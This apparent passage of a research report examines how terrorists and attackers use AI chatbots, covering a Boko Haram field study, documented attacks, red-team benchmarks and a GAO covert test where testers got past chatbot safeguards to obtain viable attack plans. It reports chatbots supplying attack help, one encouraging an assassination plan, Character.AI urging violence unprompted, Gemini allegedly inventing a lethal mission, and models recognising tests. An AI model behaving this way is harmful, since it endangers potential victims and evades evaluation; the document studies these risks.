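Since about 2023, a growing number of attackers have used chatbots to get the kind of technical help that Islamic State's planners once gave. The best evidence of a group doing this comes from interviews in Nigeria. For individuals, it comes mostly from police, courts and journalists.

### Boko Haram

In July 2026 Antonia Juelich, a researcher at the Cambridge Programme on AI Science & Policy, published a field study of how Boko Haram uses AI. She uses "Boko Haram" to mean two rival jihadist factions in north-east Nigeria: Islamic State West Africa Province (ISWAP) and Jama'at Ahl as-Sunnah lid-Da'wah wa'l-Jihad (JAS). Juelich held 57 interviews with 27 former members. They took place in summer 2025 and early 2026, according to her article *Terrorists Aren't Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* (2026). eNCA's *From bombmaking to motorcycle tweaks* reports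 that most of what the former members described happened in 2023 and 2024, though one could speak about 2025.

The former members named six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek. According to HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks*, the factions used them before attacks to identify captured equipment, repair weapons and improve bombs, during attacks to get tactical advice, and afterwards to review what had gone wrong. One former fighter said the group had once sent 200 men and lost 60, and learned with the help of AI that it sometimes made sense to send only 20. Others said their bombs had become more powerful.

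Changes like these could make a group deadlier while its weapons and targets stay the same. Breaking Defense (2026) argues that AI could make terrorists' conventional attacks substantially deadlier, because technical incompetence and poor logistics are major reasons such attacks fail.

Only specialists used the chatbots. Foreign operatives, some of them linked to Islamic State, trained selected commanders, and one session included 30 to 50 leaders and fighters. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, describes dozens of members watching a big screen while visitors they called "the white guys" coached them. Both factions then set up AI teams of five to 20 people, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Ordinary fighters had to pass their questions to a commander or one of these teams. Boko Haram's leaders would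 therefore have controlled both the questions about harder attacks and the decision to try one.

In the best-known episode, a defensive trench stopped ISWAP fighters who were attacking an army base on motorcycles. They had seen motorcycles jump over bridges in a film, and they asked a chatbot how to do the same. According to The Decoder's *Terrorist groups are using every major AI chatbot for attack planning*, 18 fighters died in training and eight learned to make the jump. A former member told Juelich that they could jump the next time they attacked.

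Accounts differ on how that attack ended. Dexter Ingram, a former US counterterrorism official, writes in *The Handler Was the App* that the fighters took the base. *Incident 1624* (2026), an entry in the AI Incident Database, tentatively identifies the attack as an assault on Kukawa in November 2024. The entry relies on a news report that doesn't mention AI, in which the state's governor praises the army for defeating the attackers. If that identification is right, the attack may have failed.

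ISWAP changed only how it reached its target, not the kind of target it chose, so the episode is an example of better execution rather than substitution. The idea came from a film, and the chatbot's answer helped make it seem feasible. The group then accepted heavy losses to master the technique, which shows how far an organisation may go once it believes a difficult plan can work. But it had a strong reason to try something difficult, because the trench had already stopped its simpler plan. This fits Jackson and Frelinger's suggestion that groups invest in more advanced methods mainly when they can't reach a target without them.

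Former members also said that AI had helped them build better armed drones. ASIS International quotes a passage from Juelich's report saying that several improvements together "enabled complex operations", such as coordinated drone attacks at several sites. Islamic State was using armed drones years before these chatbots existed, so this is not clear evidence of substitution. HSToday notes that the study does not claim AI enabled attacks that would otherwise have been impossible.

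Juelich concludes that Boko Haram's use of AI "remains conventional". But some former members told her that the group had considered mass-casualty weapons, and some said they were open to them. Neither of the group's factions has been able to acquire CBRN weapons, according to ADF Magazine.

These findings suggest that unblocking is possible, since at least some members were interested in such weapons but the group didn't have them. Its likelihood depends on why the group didn't pursue the idea further. Better AI might revive the idea if the group lacked the skill, but technical help would matter less if its leaders thought the weapons would lose them support or were unnecessary for a war they were fighting with guns and bombs.

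Boko Haram had chatbots, people trained to use them and ways around refusals, yet apparently did not turn to chemical or biological weapons. This is some evidence that AI assistance does not lead attackers to switch weapons, but it is limited because the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 probably could not have helped much with such weapons. Several AI companies added safeguards against such help only in 2025, when their tests could no longer rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices. Boko Haram may therefore have kept to conventional weapons because AI had not yet made others look feasible.

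The interviews have other limitations. The former members were recalling events from a year or more earlier, and Juelich had no chat logs to check their accounts against. They were mid-level commanders and technical specialists who had left the group and were willing to talk, so they may not be typical. Some may have exaggerated how advanced their work was, or credited the chatbots with expertise that came from the foreign trainers.

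Juelich's study also does not compare Boko Haram with a similar group that lacked AI, or measure how much AI improved Boko Haram's capabilities. The factions might have found the same tactics by trial and error or by asking the foreign trainers. The interviews are therefore better evidence of what Boko Haram used AI for than of how much difference it made.

### How quickly terrorists are adopting AI

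Juelich told AFP, in an interview published by eNCA, that terrorist groups had adopted AI much faster and more systematically than researchers thought. Other researchers had been trying to explain why adoption was slow. *Mapping Terrorist AI Use* (Wells, 2025) found that several groups had experimented with generative AI, mainly to improve things they already did, but described overall adoption as relatively slow.

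Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026), in *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats?*, also see little evidence that AI gives terrorists new capabilities. They cite an unpublished 2026 paper by Thomas Hegghammer, a scholar of jihadism, who wrote that jihadis do not appear to be using generative AI now and attributed this to a lack of operational need. Terrorists may also worry that the authorities can monitor their chats or that the answers are wrong. Some movements, especially those that value religious authority, could lose legitimacy with their supporters by relying on a machine.

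The two sides partly relied on different evidence. Before Juelich's study, most research drew on what terrorists left in online forums and chat groups, according to France 24's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* (2026). A group that restricts AI to a small team with encrypted laptops leaves little there. Graig Klein, a terrorism researcher at Leiden University, told France 24 that Juelich's interviews supported what his own work had begun to uncover.

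Glazzard and colleagues also point out that digital technology is unevenly distributed, with only 13% of people in Chad online in 2025. But a group can use AI even where most people have no internet access. Boko Haram, which operates around Lake Chad, needed only a few connected laptops, which Islamic State supplied.

Boko Haram may still be unusual, because it had foreign trainers and paid subscriptions, and Juelich describes it as one of the most adaptable violent groups. Juelich argues that Islamic State has probably trained other affiliates too, because it shares technical skills across its network. That inference is reasonable, but it is not direct evidence that those affiliates use AI in the same way.

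If Hegghammer is right that jihadis have no operational need for AI, most of the attacks they want to carry out must be ones they can already manage. ISWAP did need it, because it was fighting an army behind trenches. Someone planning to stab strangers in a European city usually faces no comparable obstacle, and may have little reason to ask a chatbot for help with a harder attack.

Researchers disagree about how quickly terrorists are adopting AI, but they mostly agree about what terrorists use it for. In the Washington Examiner's *How Boko Haram adopted artificial intelligence* (2026), Juelich describes AI as an "operational assistant" that helps with everyday problems. The national security expert Rebecca Hersman told the newspaper that terrorists use AI less for futuristic weapons than for tasks such as surveillance, choosing targets and basic bomb-making. CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence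 and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that AI's effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary".

When attackers use AI to choose targets, it can do more than help with plans they have already made. A chatbot that compares possible targets could lead an attacker to choose a different one, even if the weapon and the intended number of deaths stayed the same. Hersman mentions choosing targets only in passing, so her remark doesn't show how often this has happened.

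### Collections of cases

*The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (Hall, 2025), by Jonathan Hall, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, considers seven kinds of harm that terrorists might cause with generative AI. But as of July 2025, Hall knew of only one case in which someone had planned an attack in conversation with a chatbot, and he acknowledged that the absence of AI-enabled attacks could mean the issue was "overblown", according to LADbible's *Security expert issues chilling warning over how AI could be used*.

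*Tell me how to make a bomb* (Renard, Cook and Vlagyimirova, International Centre for Counter-Terrorism, October 2026) analysed twelve violent plots in which people used AI chatbots. The centre had identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025.

Clara Broekaert and Webber compiled a separate database of plots and attacks in 2025 in which people used AI for operational planning. According to Small Wars Journal, they found that plotters used AI mainly to learn about subjects such as explosives and secrecy, to create images of the planned attack, and to refine their tactics with step-by-step advice. Small Wars Journal's *Is AI Moving From Propaganda to Operations in Terrorist Organizations?* (2026) says that the number of such plots rose significantly during the year.

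Any of these uses might affect what an attacker chooses. Someone may ask about explosives after deciding on a bomb, or ask in order to decide between a bomb and a knife. Pictures of an attack might make it seem more achievable without making the person more skilled. A list of uses can't show whether the attacker had already chosen.

The largest count comes from Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that monitors terrorists' use of the internet. According to Ingram, by July 2026 it had logged more than 30 public cases in which AI had assisted terrorism or mass violence. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. That total includes deaths in attacks where somebody had used AI, and does not measure how many people would have survived if AI had not been used.

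The three collections probably include many of the same cases, so their totals can't be added together. The increase is also hard to interpret. As people use chatbots for more everyday tasks, more attackers will use them too, even if AI has no effect on their plans. Investigators have also become more likely to look for chat logs. The cases are few compared with the 45 completed, failed and foiled attacks that EU member states reported to Europol for 2025 alone, although the collections use different definitions and cover different places.

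The table gives some of the better-known cases, including one that rests on allegations in a lawsuit.

| Case | Weapon | Target | How AI was involved | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsor, December 2021 | Crossbow | Queen Elizabeth II | The attacker discussed his plan with a companion chatbot | Arrest at Windsor Castle and a nine-year sentence |
| ISWAP, about 2024 | Usual weapons, with motorcycles | Army base | Advice on crossing a trench after a failed attack | 18 deaths in training; fighters later crossed a trench |
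| Las Vegas, January 2025 | Vehicle with fuel and fireworks | Entrance of a Trump hotel | Questions about explosives and ammunition | Attacker died; seven minor injuries |
| Palm Springs, May 2025 | Car bomb | Fertility clinic | Questions about explosives | Attacker died; four injured |
| Miami, September 2025 (alleged) | Knives | A truck that did not exist | The chatbot allegedly invented the mission | No attack; the man later killed himself |
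| New Delhi, November 2025 | Car bomb | Area near the Red Fort | Research on bomb-making | More than ten deaths |
| Tumbler Ridge, February 2026 | Firearms | Family home and school | OpenAI had banned the attacker's account over violent content | Eight victims killed |
| Montreal, August 2026 | Not public | School | Alleged use in planning | Arrest of a teenager |

Apart from the Miami case, the known weapons are all familiar from records that predate chatbots. The table contains no CBRN weapon. Some of the attacks were very deadly, but guns and bombs have often killed that many people without help from AI.

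### Four attacks

On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas, and the vehicle exploded. Las Vegas police said he had asked ChatGPT about explosives, ammunition and fireworks while preparing the attack. OpenAI said the chatbot had given him publicly available information and warned him against harmful or illegal activity.

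Police said Livelsberger's writings indicated that he had first considered the glass walkway at the Grand Canyon, and that they did not know why he chose Las Vegas instead. He may have chosen it for the hotel's connection to Donald Trump or for publicity, and nothing police released suggested that ChatGPT prompted the change. He already had military training, so he may have needed little technical help. He described the explosion as a wake-up call rather than a terrorist attack, which doesn't suggest that AI had led him to want more deaths.

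In May 2025 Guy Bartkus set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California. The explosion killed him and injured four other people. According to a US federal complaint, Bartkus had used an AI chat application to research powerful explosions. The complaint charged another man, Daniel Park, with supplying large quantities of bomb-making material to Bartkus. Park shared Bartkus's extreme views and had stayed at his home. Like the Khayat brothers in Sydney, Bartkus had materials and a sympathetic accomplice as well as advice, so it's difficult to know how much the chatbot mattered.

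The car explosion near New Delhi's Red Fort in November 2025 was much deadlier. *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports that an al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making beforehand. Indian police had recently seized nearly three tonnes of explosives and related material from the same network. Accumulating so much would have taken suppliers, storage and time, which suggests a serious commitment to bombing. AI helped with execution at most if members could already build the device, but it may have made the bombing possible if they could not.

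In February 2026 an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, killed two family members at home and six people at a secondary school. OpenAI said it had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 because of violent content. Staff had considered contacting the police but decided the activity did not meet the company's threshold of a credible and imminent risk.

The ban shows that OpenAI had noticed the attacker's interest in violence about eight months before the shooting. This is earlier evidence than police usually have, but it doesn't establish whether ChatGPT strengthened that interest or only recorded it. The ban itself also doesn't show whether the attacker had already chosen a weapon, a target or a number of victims.

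None of the four cases clearly shows an attacker abandoning a simple weapon for a harder one because of a chatbot's answer. Only Livelsberger is known to have considered a different plan, and he changed the target.

### Information, suggestions and encouragement

The attackers in Las Vegas, Palm Springs and New Delhi reportedly asked chatbots for information. Answers to such questions could improve an attack or make a harder one seem feasible, but the attacker decides what to ask about. A chatbot can also suggest a target or method the person has not thought of, or encourage a plan without giving technical help. Most uplift tests measure only the information, not these other kinds of influence.

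Encouragement from a chatbot played the largest part in the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who went to Windsor Castle with a crossbow on Christmas Day 2021 to kill the Queen. He had exchanged thousands of messages with Sarai, a chatbot he regarded as his girlfriend. When he told it he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it replied that this was "very wise".

The chatbot Sarai could have influenced Chail without telling him anything about crossbows. It may have made him more determined or confident, but it probably didn't give him the idea for the attack. Prosecutors said he had previously applied for military and police jobs to get close to the royal family, and he began using the chatbot only in the weeks before his arrest. He was also mentally ill. A person who already wants to attack may seek encouragement, so the messages alone can't show whether he would have gone to Windsor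 without the chatbot's encouragement.

The Miami case is more unusual because the chatbot allegedly supplied the plan. Ingram describes a wrongful death lawsuit that Jonathan Gavalas's father filed against Google in March 2026. It alleges that Gavalas came to believe Google's chatbot, Gemini, was conscious, in love with him and held captive by federal agents. In September 2025 he went to a storage facility near Miami's airport, armed and in tactical gear, to intercept a truck that he thought was carrying Gemini's robot body. According to the lawsuit, his task was to stage a catastrophic accident that would destroy the truck and kill any witnesses. No truck arrived, and three days later he killed himself.

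Two months earlier, Gavalas had been using Gemini for shopping lists and travel planning. He had no known ideology or connection to a violent group. If the allegations are true, this is a much clearer case of entry than the others. But he allegedly went to the airport because the chatbot had given him a false reason to attack, not because it had made a difficult attack easier. Google says that Gemini identified itself as AI and repeatedly directed him to a crisis line, and the court has not yet decided the case.

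Glazzard and colleagues doubt that chatbots alone will produce many terrorists. They describe radicalisation as a complex social process in which technology may play a part but rarely causes someone to become a terrorist. People often resist persuasion and interpret what they read through their existing beliefs. The allegations about Gemini concern one man in the middle of a divorce, so they don't refute this, but they do show that someone could be drawn into terrorism through a relationship with a chatbot, even if the model gave no help with weapons.

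A chatbot can also suggest new ideas in response to an ordinary request for information. When Boko Haram members asked what had gone wrong in an attack, they were inviting the chatbot to propose something different. Someone who asks how to attack a particular target might likewise get an answer that recommends another. Researchers could tell from full logs who first mentioned the new idea, but not from a police summary stating that someone "used AI to plan an attack".

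The likely effect of better models depends on whether attackers get information, encouragement or suggestions from them. If attackers mostly look for information, the effect should depend on whether a model can help and whether it refuses. Encouragement could be just as dangerous from a weak model, as Chail's case suggests. The effect of suggestions would depend on both the model's abilities and how readily it steers the user, and suggestions could reduce harm if they led someone towards a less dangerous plan or away from violence.

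### Why known cases may mislead

The collections contain only attackers whose use of AI became public. Careless attackers are more likely to be included because they may use a personal account, keep their messages and ask openly about violence. Careful attackers may delete their chats or run a model on their own computer. Boko Haram's teams used encrypted laptops and switched between accounts, and researchers learned the details only because former members agreed to talk.

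If careful attackers are also more capable, the known cases will make attackers who use AI look less skilled than they are, and may make simple weapons look more common than they are. But the bias could go the other way, since complicated plots are easier to detect.

Suppose that 100 plotters use chatbots and 20 of them switch to a harder weapon. If investigators discover 40 of the 80 simple plots, the apparent rate of switching depends heavily on how many of the 20 harder plots they also discover.

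| Share of harder plots discovered | Simple plots found | Harder plots found | Harder plots as a share of known cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 40 | 2 | 5% |
| 50% | 40 | 10 | 20% |
| 90% | 40 | 18 | 31% |

The true share is 20% in every row. Researchers don't know which row is closest to reality, so they can't use the proportion of simple weapons among known cases to estimate how many people switched because of AI.

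Early collections of cases will over-represent people who kept to simple weapons, because a knife attack may happen within days of the decision to attack, while an attempt at a biological weapon may take months or years. People who gave up because a chatbot discouraged them, or because it made the attack look too difficult, will mostly be missing from them.

Even when investigators have the chat logs, the logs often start too late to include an earlier plan. The Würzburg messages were unusual because the attacker stated his plan before his contact proposed another. A similar exchange with a chatbot would be good evidence of substitution if the person then adopted the new plan and had no other reason to switch.

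AI companies may hold better records than those the police release. Hersman notes that companies can detect suspicious behaviour, intelligence agencies may have classified reports, and researchers can gather information from interviews, but nobody has a safe way to combine these sources. She has proposed a centre where cleared government officials and company representatives could combine them. If the centre had access to a user's earlier conversations, it could check whether the user's interest in a weapon came before or after the chatbot's advice, although the user might have discussed the original plan somewhere else.

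## Tests of chatbots and trials with volunteers

Real attackers' chat logs often start after the attacker has settled on a plan. Researchers posing as attackers can control what a chatbot is told first, and researchers running trials can compare people who have AI with people who don't. Either method could help show whether AI changes what people choose, but most tests and trials have measured how well a model helps with a plan that somebody else picked.

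### Tests by people posing as attackers

Tech Against Terrorism, which also keeps the count of AI-assisted attacks, benchmarked 27 models in *AI Terrorism Blind Spot*, published in July 2026. About a third of the nearly 2,500 responses gave a would-be attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they began by refusing but then gave the content.

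In *Guardrails Under Test* (Hadley, 2026), the organisation's director describes how his team listed 152 ways that terrorists could misuse AI and tested 26 of them. Each test was a single question with no follow-up. The team also varied the reason given for each request, which alone could raise the compliance rate from 17% to 42%. To measure uplift, they ran equivalent web searches and graded the difference between the search results and the model's answer. On CBRN weapons and explosives, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond public information, and nine gave answers that were also accurate and detailed enough to act on.

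Hadley calls these figures a lower bound, because a real user would ask again after a refusal. But the graders judged the content of the answers, and nobody had to carry them out. The method also gives no weight to confident but wrong answers, although these could still affect how feasible an attack seems.

The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but only about a third of those about knives, improvised chemical weapons and acquiring firearms. Someone who wanted to build a bomb and kept being refused might therefore switch to a weapon that the chatbot would discuss. Fewer people would probably die if that weapon were a knife, but the result with an improvised chemical weapon would depend on whether the advice was any good.

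The models also complied with about two-thirds of requests about operational security, planning with AI agents and autonomous operations. Advice on avoiding detection could help with almost any attack, but it might matter most for complicated ones, which are easier to detect.

Tech Against Terrorism's testers wrote each request about a particular kind of misuse, so they had usually chosen the subject before the model answered. This also seems true of a larger round in October 2026, which covered more than 130 models and hundreds of requests. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* reports that three in five models failed, meaning they scored below 90 out of 100 or gave at least one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This is a share of models rather than responses, so it doesn't show that models had become more helpful to attackers since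 July.

Some terrorism researchers doubt that the help matters much. In DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026), Rueben Dass said that AI might give attackers more information faster but was unlikely to make an attack more successful. He did not expect it to cause many more attacks. Hadley replied that people who lack time, resources or ability can now get further, and that a "bomb-making coach" is quite different from a manual. A coach could also answer doubts that might have led someone to give up or choose a simpler plan. Hadley thinks these small nudges add up over a long conversation, but a benchmark of single questions can't measure them.

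The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and CNN tested fewer chatbots, but in situations closer to ordinary use. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, they created accounts for 13-year-old boys and tried ten popular chatbots in November and December 2025. They used 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and synagogue bombings. Eight of the ten would help. Snapchat's My AI and Anthropic's Claude refused most of the time, while Perplexity and Meta AI helped in almost every case.

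CCDH and CNN also recorded whether the chatbots tried to talk the user out of violence. On average, they did so in only 12% of cases and helped in about three-quarters, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Only Claude discouraged the user reliably. Discouragement matters for attackers' choices because a refusal only withholds help, while an objection might lead the user to reconsider the plan, much as members of violent groups sometimes restrain one another.

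The CCDH scenarios set the kind of attack in advance, though responses from Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters, were a partial exception. IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests* reports that Character.AI encouraged violence in seven cases and urged action against public figures without being asked. The test produced more than 700 responses, so if the researchers tested all ten chatbots equally, Character.AI encouraged violence in about a tenth of its responses. Suggestions like these could contribute to people's entry into violence.

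### What the chatbots proposed to US government testers

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for the US Congress, specified less of the plan in advance. Its report *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans*, released on November 18, 2026, describes secret tests of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini that spring. After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two chatbots to each scenario and did not disclose the assignments.

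All four chatbots produced a plan in less than 12 hours. Their safeguards intervened in every test, but GAO got past them. GAO checked the plans through research, surveillance and interviews with experts, and concluded that each contained enough information to plan and execute an attack.

In the bomb scenario, GAO had already chosen the weapon and the intended scale. The chatbots largely chose the target, each naming a particular building in a major city and an exact date and time. They also proposed putting the bomb in a vehicle. In the grid scenario, GAO chose the kind of target and the chatbots proposed the weapon, with one suggesting a drone and the other firearms.

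The grid scenario comes closest to showing a chatbot choosing a weapon for an attacker. Two people with the same aim might end up with different weapons because they used different chatbots. But GAO ran each test only once and kept its prompts secret, so the difference between the chatbots' answers could be due to chance or to what the testers typed. The testers were also trying to obtain a plan, so unlike the Würzburg attacker, they had no earlier preference that a chatbot's suggestion could change.

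According to GAO, the chatbots assembled existing information into plans within hours rather than weeks or months. The time saved might matter to an impatient attacker, but finding materials and doing the work would still take time.

All four companies told GAO that they had improved their products since the tests. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), Anthropic disputed the comparison between models and said it uses several layers of protection because any one of them can fail. Its objection to the comparison is reasonable, since the chatbots were tested on different scenarios, with one attempt each.

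One company also reviewed more than 300 of GAO's prompts. It said that its model had given harmless answers to a third, refused a third, and responded to the rest by redirecting the user towards something less harmful. Kevin Walsh, who directed the work at GAO, replied that his team had still obtained the information it wanted. But a chatbot that often redirects people might still lead some attackers to choose less harmful plans, because they might not keep pressing as GAO's testers did.

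*From Lab Expertise to Chat Interface* (Alexe, 2026) discusses transcripts that biosecurity experts shared with the New York Times. In one, a model ranked livestock diseases by the economic damage they could cause. Such a ranking could create what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. Developers responded that many of the tests used older models, and that the examples did not meaningfully increase an untrained person's ability to cause harm. The second response concerns ability, so it leaves open whether such a list could affect what someone tries.

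The table separates what the testers decided from what the chatbots added.

| Test | Chosen by the testers | Proposed by the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Tech Against Terrorism | The kind of misuse in each request | Details of the answer |
| CCDH and CNN | The kind of attack | Mostly details; in seven cases, violence that the user had not asked about |
| GAO, bomb | Weapon and mass casualties | Use of a vehicle, the building, the date and time |
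| GAO, electrical grid | Kind of target and economic harm | Drone or firearms, and particular sites |
| Biosecurity transcript in Alexe | Livestock diseases | A ranking by economic damage |

Testers could study suggestions more directly by telling a chatbot about a simple plan and recording whether it recommended a harder one, a safer one or none. They would need to repeat each conversation many times, because a model's answers can vary. They would also have to consider whether the model recognised the test, because it might then give more cautious suggestions than it would give an attacker. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

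### Trials of what people can do with AI

Human uplift trials test what people can do with a chatbot's suggestions, which even a full record of those suggestions wouldn't show. Researchers give some participants AI and others only ordinary sources, such as web search, and compare their results.

RAND ran one of the first of these tests in 2023, using the chatbots of the time. In *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (2024), Mouton, Lucas and Guest assigned small teams to play violent groups planning a biological attack. Each team had seven weeks, and each member could work up to 80 hours. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had a chatbot. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in viability between the two groups.

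In 2025, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, a technical document released with the model, described a computer-based trial with a different result. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25% on average, while those with Claude Opus 4 scored 63%. The groups were small, and the trial tested only written plans. Still, Anthropic was among the companies that added safeguards that year.

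*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also did better than experts without AI on three of the four sets that the experts attempted. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, which suggests that the novices did not always know what to ask or which answer to trust.

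AI was much less help in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the main sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. In that group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. Across the tasks combined, AI made success an estimated 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The results are therefore consistent with anything from a small disadvantage to a substantial benefit.

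The laboratory trial used models from mid-2025. Current models are considerably better and might help novices more, especially if the models can work out what went wrong from a description or picture. But the contrast between the trials fits Danzig's view of how much biology depends on hands-on skill.

AI assistance may also change how feasible an attack seems. Someone considering a biological attack would read and plan first, and AI helps most at those stages. If they went well, the person might expect the laboratory work to go well too, and find out otherwise only after giving up a simpler plan. The trials used different tasks and participants, so they don't establish that this would happen. Researchers could test it by asking novices to predict their laboratory results after planning with AI, then comparing the predictions with their actual results.

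Like a fixed-intent profile, these trials could not show a change of goal, because the organisers assigned the goal. RAND's teams could not switch to a truck bomb if they thought it would suit their group better. The novices in the laboratory could not choose an easier project, and nobody asked them whether AI had made them want to attempt a harder one.

### Whether AI makes people overrate their ability

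The main results of the biology trials are about what people achieved, not how well they expected to do. Studies of harmless tasks provide some indirect evidence about expectations.

In *AI Makes You Smarter But None the Wiser* (2026), Fernandes, Villa and colleagues asked 246 people to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test with ChatGPT's help. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population without AI, but they overestimated their own scores by about four points. People who knew more about AI judged their performance less accurately. If would-be attackers made the same mistake, AI could raise their expectations more than their chances of success.

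METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found a wider gap among professionals. In a 2025 trial, it randomly allowed or forbade AI on 246 programming tasks, done by 16 experienced developers on projects they knew well. The developers expected AI to cut their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. Programming tools have improved greatly since then, so the slowdown is out of date. But the developers misjudged the effect even after finishing the work, despite having far more experience of their task than a first-time attacker would have.

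People can also become overconfident without AI. *Searching for Explanations* (Fisher, Goddu and Keil, 2015) found that people who had just searched the internet for answers rated their ability to explain unrelated subjects more highly than people who had not searched. Web search may therefore already have made some weapons look easier than they are. To isolate the effect of AI, researchers would need to compare its users with people who had searched the web, rather than people who had no help.

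Alexe argues that chatbots can make people with some relevant background more confident by joining scattered information into a coherent plan and checking whether it is feasible. This is plausible, but the transcripts came from experts testing the models, and they don't measure how confident a would-be attacker would have felt.

The studies of harmless tasks have a similar weakness. Overestimating a test score by four points has no serious consequences, whereas an attacker who overestimates a plan's chances may die or go to prison. People might check their beliefs more carefully when the stakes are higher, but someone planning an attack can't easily ask an expert for a second opinion or rehearse the whole plan. A chatbot may also lower expectations by explaining how difficult a weapon is to make. Its effect on how feasible an attack seems probably depends on the person, the model and the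 weapon.

### An experiment that could observe choice

Researchers could use legal projects to study safely how AI assistance affects people's choices. For example, volunteers could choose between assembling a simple lamp from a kit and building a small weather station that sends its readings to a phone. They would receive $50 for a working lamp, $200 for a working weather station, and nothing if the project failed.

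The researchers would first ask the volunteers which project they preferred and how they rated their chances of completing each one. They would then randomly assign half of them to use an AI model and the other half to use only web search. After an hour of planning, the volunteers would rate their chances again, make a final choice and build the project. Because the researchers had asked at the start, they would know what each person had intended before using AI.

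The figures below are invented, to show how AI could change a choice by changing a belief.

| | Lamp | Weather station |
|---|---|---|
| Expected chance of success with web search | 80% | 10% |
| Expected average payment with web search | $40 | $20 |
| Expected chance of success with AI | 80% | 40% |
| Expected average payment with AI | $40 | $80 |
| Actual chance of success with AI | 80% | 15% |
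| Actual average payment with AI | $40 | $30 |

A volunteer who wanted to earn as much as possible would choose the lamp with web search and the weather station with AI. AI would make the harder project slightly more achievable, but the volunteer would earn less on average after switching. An ordinary uplift trial that assigned everyone the weather station would record only the improvement in the chance of success.

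The experiment could also separate several of the effects that look alike in real cases. A volunteer who at first preferred the lamp but switched to the weather station after using AI would be an example of substitution. One who had wanted to build the weather station from the start, but thought it was too difficult, would be an example of unblocking. To study entry, the researchers could offer a small fixed payment for doing neither project and see whether AI led fewer people to take it. Escalation would need a different task, such as having volunteers set themselves a fundraising target for a charity and seeing whether they increased the target after planning with AI.

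Researchers could add more groups to test why people switched. One group might use a model that gave accurate instructions in a neutral tone, and another a model that gave the same instructions with a lot of encouragement. If only the second group switched more often, the encouragement would matter more than the instructions. The researchers could also make some volunteers pay a deposit that they would lose if the project failed, to see whether a dislike of failure kept them with the lamp.

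The experiment wouldn't need to be very large. If 30% of people chose the weather station with web search and 45% chose it with AI, about 160 volunteers in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting smaller effects or comparing several versions of the model would require more volunteers.

The volunteers would not be violent, and a weather station would provoke no moral objections or threats of reprisal. The results could therefore show how people respond when AI makes something difficult look feasible, but not how many attackers want to kill more people. They would be most relevant to attackers who choose a simple weapon mainly because they expect a harder one to fail.

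Evidence from ordinary work suggests that AI affects which tasks people take on. When METR tried to repeat its trial with newer tools, 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, according to *We Are Changing Our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026). They may have been avoiding tedium more than difficulty.

For *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of their work with Claude would not have been done otherwise. This included small repairs and convenient extras as well as ambitious projects. The figure relies on people guessing afterwards what they would have done without AI, a problem an experiment could avoid by asking them beforehand.

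## Whether cyberattackers who use AI pick larger or different targets

Cyberattacks provide evidence of how some real attackers use AI. They are far more frequent than terrorist attacks, and when attackers direct AI agents, the company running the model may be able to read their instructions afterwards. Investigators can also count the victims and record what kind of organisation each one is, so a change of target is easier to detect than a change in how many people an attacker hopes to kill.

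The "target uplift" modelled in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* would require a move to larger or better-defended victims. A criminal who used to break into five small firms a month and now breaks into fifty would not meet that condition, because the victims are the same kind as before.

The main weakness of the comparison is that most of these attackers want money. A criminal may demand a bigger ransom, but usually has no number of deaths in mind, so cybercrime can't show whether AI leads people to want more deaths.

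### Campaigns by individuals and small groups

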